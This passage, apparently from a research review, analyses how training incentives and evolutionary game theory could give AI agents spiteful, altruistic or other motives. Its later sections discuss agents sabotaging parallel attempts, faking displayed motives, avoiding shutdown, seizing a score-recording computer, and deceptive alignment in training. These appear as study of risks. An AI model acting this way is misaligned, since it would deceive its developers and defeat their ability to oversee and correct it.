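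Experiments support the prediction that local competition favours harm. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, found that spiteful strains of a bacterium did better when competition was local. People also respond to local competition, without any selection over generations. Barker and Barclay (2016), in *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others*, found more harm under local competition in a series of economic games, including when players had earned their money. Under local competition, players were also more willing to harm members of their own group than outsiders, because they were competing with their own group.

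In *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*, Cason, Riedl and colleagues (2026) had strangers play a game in which they could help or hurt one another. When players competed only within isolated groups, they often hurt others out of spite or in retaliation, which damaged cooperation. When competition extended across several groups, they hurt others mainly to punish free-riders, which supported cooperation, and they rewarded those who helped. The players were people who could work out which actions would benefit them, so the results don't establish that a trained agent would acquire the same habits.

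### Rivals an agent cannot reach

Relative scoring favours harm only if an agent can affect those it must outscore. Two runners who are timed on different days can't trip each other, even if only the faster one gets a prize. Rivals that share a space, such as a simulated field or a cage of laying hens, can affect each other.

This distinction matters for group-relative policy optimisation, a widely used method of training language models by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, strengthening whatever led to above-average results. The attempts usually run separately, so nothing that happens in one can change the reward of another, even though the arithmetic looks like the relative scoring above. In the derivation, *d* is then zero for every available act, and giving up *c* to do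 harm only lowers the score. Comparing rewards with the average just makes learning less noisy.

The incentive could come back if the attempts shared something, such as a disk, limited computing time, or an outside website. An attempt that deleted another's files would then look better by comparison, and crediting each attempt separately would strengthen the sabotage, just as it strengthened keeping when a model played its own copy. Separating the attempts also doesn't help when each one is a game against an opponent and the reward goes to the winner, because the opponent's loss is part of the reward before the algorithm averages anything.

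Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to tournaments. He suggests splitting the entrants into two pools at random, letting each entrant play only against the other pool, and ranking it only within its own. An entrant then has no stake in its opponents' scores, because it never competes with them for rank. However, each entrant meets only about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable. Also, if the organisers publish everyone's scores, outsiders may merge the two lists and admire the overall winner. Entrants who expect this have a reason to be spiteful again.

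### Four routes to a spiteful motive

So far this section has covered which harmful acts training rewards. In a 2023 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, Macé and colleagues ask how training could produce spite as a motive. Their definition covers general ill will, hostility toward a particular group, and vengefulness, meaning a desire to hurt those who seem to have done wrong. It excludes punishment meant only to deter future wrongs. They describe four ways such a motive might arise.

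In the route closest to the derivation above, spite is a direct proxy for reward. If harming rivals reliably raises an agent's score, training may strengthen a desire to harm them. This route has the clearest conditions, since a developer can check whether the score compares agents that can affect one another. But the same training would also reward an agent that only wanted to win, and that agent would behave like a spiteful one until a rival's loss stopped affecting the ranking.

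Spite can also work as a commitment device, because others give way to an agent they believe will accept heavy losses in a fight. This benefit comes from changing what others do, so training could reward spite even when the score counts only the agent's own payoff.

An agent might instead pick up spite from people. If it learns by imitating someone who retaliates even when retaliation gains nothing, a desire for revenge may predict that person's actions well. Demonstrations that aren't spiteful could have the same effect. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, and an agent could learn a desire to beat others from that mistake. Checking a game's scoring rule would not reveal this risk, because it comes from the training data.

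The remaining route is faulty generalisation, which can turn a sensible policy into a spiteful one outside the training distribution. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If the threat works, nobody betrays anyone during training, so the agents never carry out the punishment. An agent whose threat is far too harsh then scores the same as one whose threat is moderate, and training cannot correct it. The difference appears only when someone later betrays another agent, perhaps by accident.

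Macé and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with human revenge. People probably evolved to want revenge because it deters others, yet people in experiments take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. They also observe that humans rarely have a general wish to seriously harm others and more commonly direct their hostility at wrongdoers or outsiders. They say they still need to learn how strongly ordinary AI training would encourage any of these motives.

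## Which motives toward others does selection favour?

An agent that aims at something other than its own score can sometimes score higher than one that pursues the score directly, because other agents react to its motives. A spiteful agent, for example, can win concessions by being willing to fight. Generosity can also raise an agent's score if a partner sees it and does more in return.

Economists study such cases with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. Agents choose the actions that best satisfy their own motives. Selection then copies agents according to the material payoffs those actions earn, whether or not the motives were satisfied. If each agent maximises its own payoff plus *a* times the other agent's payoff, we can ask which weight *a* survives when agents with other weights appear.

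### A worked example

In a model from Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, two agents each choose how much effort to make. An agent that chooses *x* when its partner chooses *x*′ gets a material payoff of

*x*(*m* + *kx*′ − *x*),

where *m* is positive and we can take *k* to lie between −1 and 1. If *k* is positive, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two people write a program together. If *k* is negative, it makes the other's less productive, as when two boats fish the same water. Each agent knows the other's weight *a*, and they play the Nash equilibrium given their motives.

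When *m* = 12 and *k* = 1/2, two selfish agents each choose an effort of 8 and earn 64 points. If one raises its effort to 8.1 and its partner doesn't react, it loses 0.01 points, because payoffs are nearly flat around the best choice. But if the partner knows that the agent will work harder, it raises its own effort to 8.025, which earns the first agent about 0.1 points. So an agent benefits from a motive to work slightly harder than a selfish agent would, provided its partner knows about it. Caring about the partner is such a motive, because effort also helps the partner.

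To find where this advantage runs out, we need to know how agents respond to each other. An agent with weight *a* does best by its own motives when

*x* = ½[*m* + *k*(1 + *a*)*x*′].

If its partner raises its effort by one unit, the agent therefore changes its own effort by *t* = *k*(1 + *a*)/2, which is the slope of its response. Now suppose everyone has weight *a*, and a mutant with a slightly different weight raises its effort by a small amount *e*. This changes the mutant's payoff in two ways:

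- Its own extra effort changes the payoff by −*akxe*. When *a* and *k* are both positive this is a loss, because the agents already work harder than is best for themselves.
- Its partner changes effort by *te*, and each unit of the partner's effort is worth *kx* to the mutant, so the response changes the payoff by *ktxe*.

The two effects cancel when *a* = *t*, so the stable weight equals the slope of the other agent's response. Substituting the formula for *t* gives *a* = *k*(1 + *a*)/2, and therefore

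*a* = *k*/(2 − *k*).

The stable weight is 1/3 when *k* = 1/2 and −1/5 when *k* = −1/2. A mutant with any other weight earns less against agents of the stable type, because its payoff has a single peak along their response line. The table gives an agent's payoff for each combination of motives, with *m* = 12.

| | Agent's motive | Partner is selfish | Partner has the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
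| ***k* = 1/2** | Selfish | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| | Altruistic (*a* = 1/3) | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| ***k* = −1/2** | Selfish | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| | Spiteful (*a* = −1/5) | 23.1 | 22.5 |

When *k* = 1/2, an altruist earns more than a selfish agent would in its place, whether its partner is altruistic or selfish. But when an altruist is paired with a selfish agent, the altruist earns 64.3 points and the selfish agent earns 66.9, so a developer who rewarded the higher scorer in each pair would select against the altruist. When *k* = −1/2, a spiteful agent likewise earns more than a selfish agent would with either kind of partner, but a population of spiteful agents averages 22.5 points, while a population of selfish agents would average 23.0.

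### Complements and substitutes

Actions are strategic complements if one player doing more makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. In the effort game, the players' efforts are complements when *k* is positive and substitutes when it is negative. Bester and Güth compared altruism with selfishness, and their result depended on whether actions were complements or substitutes. Bolle (*Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, 2000) and Possajennikov (2000) extended the model to spite. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle and Possajennikov explained how spite can be stable when each agent's action harms the other.

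In the effort game, *k* determines both whether effort helps the other agent and how the other agent responds. In games that separate the two, the response determines the sign of the stable weight. The condition *a* = *t* doesn't depend on the payoff formula. It holds at any stable weight in a symmetric two-player game with smoothly varying actions, as long as the equilibrium is not at the edge of the possible range. By symmetry, a unit of either agent's action has the same effect on the other's payoff, so that effect appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels.

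For example, suppose two neighbouring states are arming, and each wants more weapons when the other has more. Weapons harm the neighbour, but they are complements, so the stable weight on the neighbour's payoff is positive. A state that cares somewhat about its neighbour arms less, and the neighbour then arms less too. Now suppose two agents clean a shared water supply, and each sees less need to clean when the other cleans more. Cleaning helps both, but the two agents' efforts are substitutes, so the stable weight is negative. An agent that places a negative weight on its partner's payoff cleans less, and the partner makes up part of the difference.

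To predict motives this way, a developer therefore needs to know how agents adjust to each other as well as whom each action helps. The donation game creates no such incentive in either direction, because the partner's choice doesn't change the cost or benefit of giving.

### Biases that have nothing to do with others

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, proved a much more general result. In almost every game of this smooth kind, for almost every way an agent's motives could depart from its material payoff, some amount of that departure raises the payoff if others can see it. As in the effort example, a small bias barely lowers the agent's payoff directly, because the agent stays close to its best choice, but the effect on others' behaviour is usually not negligible. Selection that favours higher payoffs therefore won't settle on agents that simply maximise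 their payoffs.

The theorem doesn't say which bias will appear, and the bias need not concern other agents at all. As an example, Heifetz and colleagues use the same payoff formula as the effort game, but their agents misjudge how productive their own effort is. An agent acts as if *m* were *m* + *v*, and selection settles on

*v* = *k*²*m*/(4 − 2*k* − *k*²).

This is positive whether *k* is positive or negative, so overconfidence spreads in both cases. With *m* = 12, we can compare the resulting effort with the earlier results.

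| | Selfish agents | Stable concern for the other's payoff | Stable overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***k* = 1/2** | 8.00 | 9.00 (altruism) | 8.73 |
| ***k* = −1/2** | 4.80 | 5.00 (spite) | 5.05 |

The overconfident agents help each other more than selfish agents would when *k* = 1/2 and harm each other more when *k* = −1/2, but they don't care about each other in either case. We can predict from the payoffs which way behaviour departs from selfishness, but not whether altruism, spite or overconfidence caused it. If an overconfident agent learned how productive its effort really was, it would stop helping, while an altruist would continue.

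### When motives are hidden

So far, agents have known each other's motives. Now suppose they meet at random and can't tell motives apart. When *k* = 1/2, agents in a population with *a* = 1/3 each choose an effort of 9 and earn 67.5. A selfish mutant in this population chooses 8.25 and earns 68.1, because its partners can't see that it is selfish and keep choosing 9. Selfish agents therefore spread until everyone chooses 8 and earns 64.

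Evolution leads to payoff-maximising behaviour when motives are hidden and matching is random. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) showed this for a large set of environments in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found the same when they considered all possible preferences. An agent with some other motive survives equally well if that motive leads to the same actions, so the surviving agents need not all be selfish.

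Motives can affect others' behaviour even if they are visible only some of the time. Heifetz and colleagues model agents who see each other's overconfidence in a fraction of encounters. By their formula, with *k* = 1/2 and *m* = 12, the stable overconfidence *v* is 1.09 if motives are always visible, 0.54 if they are visible half the time, and 0.11 if they are visible in one encounter out of ten. It disappears only if motives are never visible. Heifetz and colleagues also find that a bias survives when agents always receive a noisy signal of each other's motives, but they assume that the noise has a maximum size, so a clear enough signal can show that an agent is biased.

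"Seeing" a motive may not require any insight into another agent's mind. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players who know little about each other can still reach an equilibrium if they interact over several rounds and adjust as they go. In *A theory for the evolution of other-regard*, Akçay and colleagues (2009) model animals in a similar way, with partners adjusting to each other's behaviour during an interaction while selection changes their objectives over generations. For agents in training, much therefore depends on whether they have time to adapt to their particular partner. If each agent acts once against an anonymous partner, the calculation for hidden motives applies.

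### Hidden motives and assortment

Assortment can make selfishness lose even when motives are hidden. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which motives are then stable, placing very few restrictions on what the motives could be. They found a motive that mixes self-interest with a kind of moral reasoning. An agent of this kind, which they call *homo moralis*, chooses *x* against a partner's *y* so as to maximise

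(1 − *κ*) × payoff(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × payoff(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the agent's actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same thing. The agent's "degree of morality", *κ*, is the weight it puts on the second part. An agent with *κ* = 0 is selfish, while one with *κ* = 1 always does what would be best if everyone did the same, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative.

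The stable degree of morality, *κ*, equals the assortment *r*. Suppose a rare mutant plays *x* in a population where everyone else plays *y*. It meets another mutant with probability *r* and otherwise meets a resident, so its average payoff is (1 − *r*) × payoff(*x*, *y*) + *r* × payoff(*x*, *x*). Residents with *κ* = *r* already choose the action that maximises this quantity. A mutant can therefore at best match their payoff, and it earns less if it behaves differently.

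In the donation game, giving changes the value of this formula by −(1 − *κ*) + 2*κ*, or 3*κ* − 1, whatever the partner does. The agent gives if *κ* is above one third, so when *κ* = *r* its behaviour follows Hamilton's rule. With random matching, *r* is zero and selection favours selfishness, as Ok and Vega-Redondo found. With any positive assortment, Alger and Weibull expect selection to favour some morality wherever an agent's payoff depends on what its partner does.

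*Homo moralis* doesn't care about its partner's payoff, though it can be hard to distinguish from an agent that does. In the effort game with *k* = 1/2 and *r* = 1/3, moral agents with *κ* = 1/3 and altruists with *a* = 1/3 both choose an effort of 9 when they play against their own kind. They then earn the same payoff, so selection doesn't favour either one. They behave differently if the partner makes no effort. The altruist chooses 6, the best effort for itself, because in this game nothing it does can help an idle partner. The moral agent chooses 7.2 because that would be a better rule if both followed it, and it earns 1.44 points less than it would by choosing 6, without helping anyone.

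The proof applies only to symmetric games in which the moral agents have a single best response to whatever others do, and it rules out only mutants that behave differently. Tu and Juang's *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) explains that such a model can include unequal roles if it assigns each player a role at random. An agent that might have been given its partner's role then has a stake in how players in that role fare. An agent that trains only as the buyer has no such stake, because it never meets its own type as the seller.

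Alger and Weibull also argue that *homo moralis* fits human behaviour in laboratory games. Such a player shares money with a passive recipient, may reject an unfair offer, and contributes more to public goods than a self-interested player would. This is fairly weak evidence for morality in particular, since some mixture of altruism and dislike of unfairness could produce the same behaviour.

If motives are visible and matching is also assortative, both effects operate. Repeating the earlier calculation for agents that care about each other's payoffs gives a stable weight of

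*a* = (*r* + *t*)/(1 + *rt*).

The stable weight equals the slope of the response, *t*, when the assortment, *r*, is zero, and equals *r* when *t* is zero. In the effort game with *k* = −1/2, an assortment of one quarter exactly cancels the incentive for spite, so the stable weight is zero.

### Giving to those who give

The smooth calculations above don't apply when agents can only give or keep, because a small change in motive then usually doesn't change what an agent does. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) studies games of this kind. Each agent puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on its partner's payoff and 1 − *w* on its own. Agents know their partners' *w*, and each pair plays a Nash equilibrium of the game given their motives. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their material payoffs.

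If two givers in the donation game earn 2.5 points each instead of 2, giving lowers an agent's score by only half a point when its partner also gives, but still by a full point when its partner keeps. Under Salahshour and Couzin's formulas, an agent will then give to a giver if *w* is above one eighth, and to a keeper only if *w* is above one quarter. An agent with *w* between these values is a conditional cooperator. It can sustain mutual giving with another like it, but it keeps when it meets a selfish agent, which can't gain by pretending because its motives are visible. This moderate altruism benefits the agent because it makes a partner willing to give.

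In the original donation game, both thresholds are one quarter, so conditional cooperators can't exist. An agent with *w* above one quarter gives to everyone, including selfish agents, who never give back. Selection therefore doesn't favour visible altruism in this model unless giving reduces the giver's payoff less when the partner also gives, which is the give-or-keep version of strategic complements. If giving reduces the giver's payoff more when the partner also gives, some agents become what Salahshour and Couzin call conditional defectors, who give to selfish partners and exploit altruists.

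In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma where exploiting a cooperator earned 5, cooperation evolved when the reward for mutual cooperation was above 4, even though selfish players would have defected for any reward below 5. More altruistic agents also received more cooperation. The model can't show whether selection would favour spite in the same conditions, because it doesn't allow agents to put negative weight on others' payoffs. Two conditional cooperators can also get stuck in the equilibrium where both defect, so their success depends on which equilibrium they play.

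### How much depends on the assumptions

The economist Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that work on the indirect approach considered only a few possible motives and relied on perfect observability. The range of motives has turned out to matter a great deal. When *k* = 1/2, the stable altruists choose 9 and earn 67.5, but two agents who both chose 12 would earn 72. Suppose mutants appear that are indifferent between all outcomes, so any action fits their motives. They could choose 9 with residents and 12 with each other, earning as much as residents in most encounters and more in the rest. Game theorists call this a "secret handshake". Tu and Juang show that if all preferences are possible and visible, such mutants can destabilise any inefficient outcome.

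There may be no single stable weight on others' payoffs, even when only a few motives are possible. Konrad found that in contests, a particular mixture of altruists and envious agents can be evolutionarily stable.

The secret handshake can work even if agents rarely recognise each other. Suppose each agent in the donation game sees its partner's type with probability *p*, and mutants give only when they recognise another mutant. Two mutants who meet earn 2*p* each on average, while everyone else earns nothing, so the mutants do better however small *p* is. Dekel and colleagues found that a rare but fully revealing signal can have this effect. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that the effect disappears if the signals are almost uninformative, no matter how often agents receive them.

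The approach also assumes that agents find an equilibrium of the game their motives define. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing different ones can lead to opposite conclusions about the same bias. An agent could also gain the benefit of commitment without any motive toward others. Against a selfish partner in the effort game with *k* = 1/2, an agent that always chooses about 8.57 earns 64.29 points, slightly more than the altruist's 64.26. This fixed rule is simpler than altruism but works only in that game, while a motive can guide behaviour in many games. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* studies this trade-off by penalising complexity.

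Finally, an agent might display one motive and act on another. If faking a motive had no drawback, others would ignore the display and the benefit of having the motive would disappear. The economist Robert Frank argued that human emotions are credible partly because they are hard to fake. Blushing after a lie, for instance, is automatic, and a person who could consciously control such reactions might respond more slowly to danger.

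Heifetz and colleagues model this by subtracting from each agent's payoff *c* times the square of the gap between its true and displayed overconfidence. The results below use their formulas with *k* = 1/2 and *m* = 12.

| Cost of faking, *c* | True overconfidence | Displayed overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Very large | 1.09 | 1.09 |

As faking a motive becomes easier, agents display it almost as much as before, but the motive itself weakens. A developer who watched only the display could therefore greatly overestimate how strongly the motive would influence agents once nobody was reacting to what they displayed.

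## What can be predicted when the agent's goal is unknown?

An agent that fakes a motive still has to earn a high score in training. If harming others lowers that score, a high-scoring agent can't have done it often, whatever its goal. A developer can therefore infer an upper limit on some kinds of harm without knowing anything about the agent's proxy.

### A limit on costly harm

Suppose a share *p* of training situations gives the agent an opportunity to do some harmful act, and the act scores at least *g* points less than the best alternative. An agent that takes a fraction *h* of these opportunities loses at least *p* × *g* × *h* points per situation on average. If its average score is within *e* of the best possible, this loss can't be more than *e*, so

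*h* ≤ *e*/(*pg*).

Simple averaging gives this limit, which doesn't come from a published theorem. The table uses *e* = 0.01 and *g* = 2.

| Share of situations with an opportunity, *p* | Largest share of opportunities the agent can take |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | No limit |

In the last row the formula gives 5,000 percent, so an agent that took every opportunity would still be within 0.01 points of the best score. The 5 percent limit in the first row is an average over all opportunities, so an agent could stay within it and still always harm one kind of partner, as long as that kind makes up no more than 5 percent of the opportunities.

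The same arithmetic works when harm raises the score. In the arena of four agents with relative scoring, harming one rival was worth 1 point. If one training situation in ten offers that opportunity, an agent within 0.01 points of the best score passes up at most 10 percent of those opportunities. We can predict this without knowing whether the agent is spiteful or just wants to win.

A developer can often count the opportunities and calculate how much score an agent loses by harming others, including any loss from retaliation. It is harder to determine *e*, because it depends on the best possible score, which nobody knows for most complex tasks. An agent that looks excellent may score far below the best possible, which would make the limit much weaker than it seems.

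Experiments suggest that training prevents a wrong goal only if situations that reveal it are fairly common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who proved the theorem about the mouse and the cheese, also trained agents on three maze tasks and varied the share of mazes that reveal a wrong goal. In two of the tasks, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the mazes were revealing ones. In the third task, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

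Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which an adversary chooses the training situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Suppose an agent stays within *e* of the best even on the worst selection of situations. That selection could consist entirely of opportunities for harm, so *p* is in effect 1 and the limit becomes *e*/*g*, or 0.5 percent in our example. They prove a similar guarantee for idealised training. In practice, their adversaries had difficulty exploiting revealing mazes that were very rare to begin with. In one task, training with an adversary that used a wrong estimate of the best possible score did worse than ordinary training. The remedy also requires the developer to build the revealing situations and score them correctly.

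### One game, several equilibria

How much an agent loses by harming others depends on how other agents act, which the rules of the game may not determine. In the repeated donation game with a 90 percent chance of another round, an agent that refuses a tit-for-tat partner once and then makes amends saves 1 point but loses 2.7 on average, a net loss of 1.7. Against a partner that never gives, refusing saves 1 point and loses nothing. The limit therefore predicts that agents will help among tit-for-tat players and refuse among players that never give, even though the rules and scoring are the same.

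These are only two of many possibilities. The folk theorem in game theory is, roughly, that when sufficiently patient players repeat a game, any achievable payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. In the donation game, a player can guarantee itself 0 by never giving. One equilibrium therefore has both players giving in every round. In another, one player gives in every round and its partner gives in every second round, so the first player earns 0.5 points per round on average and the partner earns 2.5. The first player keeps giving because its partner would otherwise stop giving altogether.

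This problem is most serious before training. Afterwards, a developer can watch how the agents treat each other and calculate how much an agent loses by refusing. The result applies only to those partners, because the loss changes if the developer moves the agent into a group that settled on a different equilibrium.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Agents can also settle into a pattern because of mistaken beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) studies situations where every player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, an agent might give a point to a powerful neighbour every round because it expects to be ruined if it refuses. If the neighbour would in fact do nothing, the agent loses a point every round without seeing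 any evidence that it could do better. *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) points out that players may never leave such an equilibrium unless they experiment enough with actions they normally avoid.

For the same reason, training can fail to correct an agent's own threats, as with the agents that would punish one betrayal forever. An agent can punish too harshly only after a betrayal, so the better its threat prevents betrayals, the closer *p* gets to zero.

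Accidents can make the threat matter again. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner refuses by mistake in one match out of a hundred. With a 90 percent chance of another round each time, nine more rounds follow on average. An agent that overlooks the mistake earns 2 points in each, for an average total of 18. An agent that never gives again earns 3 points in the next round, if there is one, and nothing after that, for an average total of 2.7. That is about 15 points less. An agent that scores within 0.01 points per match of the best score can therefore stop giving permanently after at most about 6.5 percent of mistakes. For an agent within 0.1 points, the limit is about 65 percent.

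So a developer can test threats by adding accidental refusals to training, but only a very well-trained agent will then have a tight limit.

### Situations that never came up

If a situation never arises in training, *p* is zero and the score doesn't limit what the agent does there. Like the shield-collecting agents, the agent may pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another case, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

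*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a result like the mouse theorem for this case. If two goals require the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some new one, even an agent with the best possible training score may be pursuing the wrong goal.

Some researchers have tried to predict new behaviour by counting the goals that fit the training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that can either shut down or keep running in a situation unlike any it has met. Suppose that if it keeps running, it can reach and repeatedly return to any of nine states, none of which came up in training. If a goal fits the training and favours shutting down, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of the nine states produces a new goal. This goal fits the training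 equally well but favours staying on, because the agent can keep returning to the valuable state. Each goal that favours shutdown leads to nine that don't, so if training picks a fitting goal at random, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 90 percent.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that it cares enough about the future, and that the goal is chosen at random. The last assumption is the least realistic, because networks learn some goals much more easily than others. Counting outcomes to predict whether the agent will help also gives answers that depend on how we describe the outcomes. If one of ten new outcomes is good for a partner, and the goal is equally likely to favour any of them, the predicted chance of helping is one in ten. If we describe the good outcome as nine slightly different ones, the chance rises to nine in eighteen, or one half.

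A less ambitious approach is to look for things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that this idea is partly right but proves that it can't rank all the options an agent might face. So in many situations, knowing that power is useful doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that predictions are better when an agent has an opportunity to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that took this opportunity could do enormous incidental harm, whatever it felt about the people it harmed.

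### Five reasons to help

Suppose five agents have trained on the repeated donation game with tit-for-tat partners. One cares about its partner, one wants a good reputation, one fears punishment, one follows the rule "give first, then copy the partner", and one wants the score itself. All five give in every round and earn the same score. Now suppose each of them meets four new cases:

- **Anonymous meeting:** the agent plays a single round, and nobody will ever know whether it gave.
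- **Powerless partner:** the agent meets the same partner repeatedly and in public, but the partner can never give or retaliate.
- **Outsider:** the partner is of a kind that was absent from training. It can repay or retaliate, but the agent's usual partners don't mind how anyone treats it.
- **Chance to seize the score:** the agent can take over the computer that records scores, which would wipe out what its partners have earned.

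| Why the agent helps | Anonymous meeting | Powerless partner | Outsider | Chance to seize the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about its partner | Gives | Gives | Gives if it also cares about outsiders | Leaves it alone |
| Wants a good reputation | Keeps | Gives if onlookers approve | Keeps | Leaves it alone if others would find out |
| Fears punishment | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Seizes it only if that would protect it from punishment |
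| Follows the rule | Gives | Gives once, then stops | Gives | The rule doesn't cover this |
| Wants the score | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Seizes it |

The agent that cares about its partner is the most dependable in these cases, but it may have learned to care only about the kind of partner it trained with. The rule-following agent treats a helpless partner like one that has refused. A real agent could also have several of these motives, and the one that prevails might vary from case to case.

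Adding the new cases to training wouldn't necessarily help. If the score still counts only the agent's own payoff, training on anonymous meetings would favour agents that keep over the one that cares. The developer has to change the score as well. If the score gave equal weight to the agent's payoff and its partner's, giving would raise it by 1 point even when nobody is watching. If one situation in ten were an anonymous meeting, an agent within 0.01 points of the best score would then keep in at most 10 percent of those meetings. But an agent that wants the score itself could still do well in this training, and it would still seize control of the score if it could.

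### Would training among other agents produce kindness?

Some people hope that an AI trained among other agents would come to care about them, much as humans came to care about each other. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, gives four arguments against this idea in *Niceness is unnatural*.

He argues that an agent can get the benefits of kindness in other ways. Our ancestors' kindness presumably helped them win allies and trust, but an agent could win both with a record of honesty, or by letting others inspect its thinking. In the table, for example, four of the five agents get the rewards of helping without caring about their partners.

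Even an agent that adopts some of its partners' goals might do so in a way we wouldn't recognise as kind. Soares points out that human kindness depends on details such as how many of others' goals we adopt, how long our patience lasts, and what we count as cheating, and he expects a very different mind to differ in these details. Power sometimes corrupts people, for example, and something we wouldn't know to guard against might corrupt an AI.

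A third argument is that the same incentives that gave humans empathy could give an AI something else, because its mind may work differently. Soares thinks people may understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy for them to find the thought of someone else's pain painful. An AI might represent itself and humans quite separately.

Finally, an AI might examine its motives and change them. Suppose it notices that it is kind to a person in front of its camera but not to people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone, or by deciding that its kindness was a mistake. Soares expects small differences in how an AI resolves such conflicts to greatly affect what it ends up wanting.

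One reader replied from the standpoint of shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many separate drives, each active in situations like those that reinforced it. The reader agrees that kindness won't appear by default but thinks developers could produce it deliberately. Evolution shaped human kindness only by shaping human minds, so developers could try to copy the mental machinery behind kindness without repeating its evolutionary history. If empathy depends on a particular design, developers would need to build that design. The reader also expects near-term AI systems to have some of these features anyway, partly because machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts. When reflecting on its values, an agent that already values altruism and approves of valuing it would try to avoid changes that it expected to remove that value. The reader concedes that getting a value to that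 point is difficult.

Both sides agree on more than this exchange might suggest. The shard-theory reader also thinks a plan to recreate the selection pressures that made humans kind is doomed, because most of the possible outcomes would be disastrous. The two sides disagree about whether developers can do better by working on the agent's design directly, and knowing the incentives isn't enough to settle this.

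Soares's arguments also weaken predictions of spite. An agent can beat its rivals without wishing them harm, and it might give up a grudge on reflection. If we can infer little about an agent's motives from its training incentives, we should be less confident in predicting either kindness or malice. In many of the remaining possibilities, the agent cares about something else and harms others as a side effect.

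### How much the order of training matters

Macé and colleagues ask whether developers could make an agent less spiteful even if they failed to give it the intended goals. The answer depends partly on what Evan Hubinger, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls path dependence. Path dependence is high when similar training runs can produce very different agents, depending on what each agent happened to learn along the way, and low when similar runs produce much the same agent regardless of how they began.

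With high path dependence, Macé and colleagues imagine that an agent first picks up a collection of proxies. At some point these settle into a more coherent goal. The agent then understands that it is in training and works out that a high score will get it deployed, where it can pursue that goal. From then on it earns high scores whatever its goal is, so training has little reason to change the goal. Developers would have to influence the agent before this happens, and two conditions must hold:

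- They can predict with enough accuracy how changes in training affect the relevant proxies, such as a tendency to harm rivals.
- They can predict whether those proxies will make the final goal more or less spiteful.

Either condition could fail. Neural networks might not learn proxies about other agents' satisfaction or frustration, even after long training in mixed-motive games. Or an agent might learn to harm others in many circumstances and still end up with a goal that attaches no value to harm.

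With low path dependence, the outcome depends on which agents score best and which of those the learning method tends to find, regardless of early proxies. Developers could then reduce spite by choosing a scoring rule that rewards less harm, even if the rule was wrong in other ways. But this works only if the agent's goal carries over to new situations as intended, and if the learning method doesn't favour deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed. Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train on situations varied enough to fix errors like the one with the coin. A deceptive agent would still pass, even in harder training situations, because it would understand what the developers wanted and do it for its own reasons.

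The evidence on path dependence is mixed. Hubinger cites language models trained on the same data that performed very differently on new tasks, which suggests high path dependence. But some networks that learn arithmetic get it wrong for a long time and then arrive at an exact method, apparently regardless of what they did before, which suggests low path dependence. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered high path dependence, and anything in between, possible too.

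Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's goals can be predicted from its training history. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to find a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

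Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. For example, if both objects had the same shape, the agent valued that shape more and learned to value the second object's colour less. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted an agent's choices from its training history alone, using the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

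A version of the model that included only the last training stage did worse, so the earlier training mattered. A version that included both stages but not their order did nearly as well as the full model. In these mazes, knowing what the agents had trained on helped the developer more than knowing the order.

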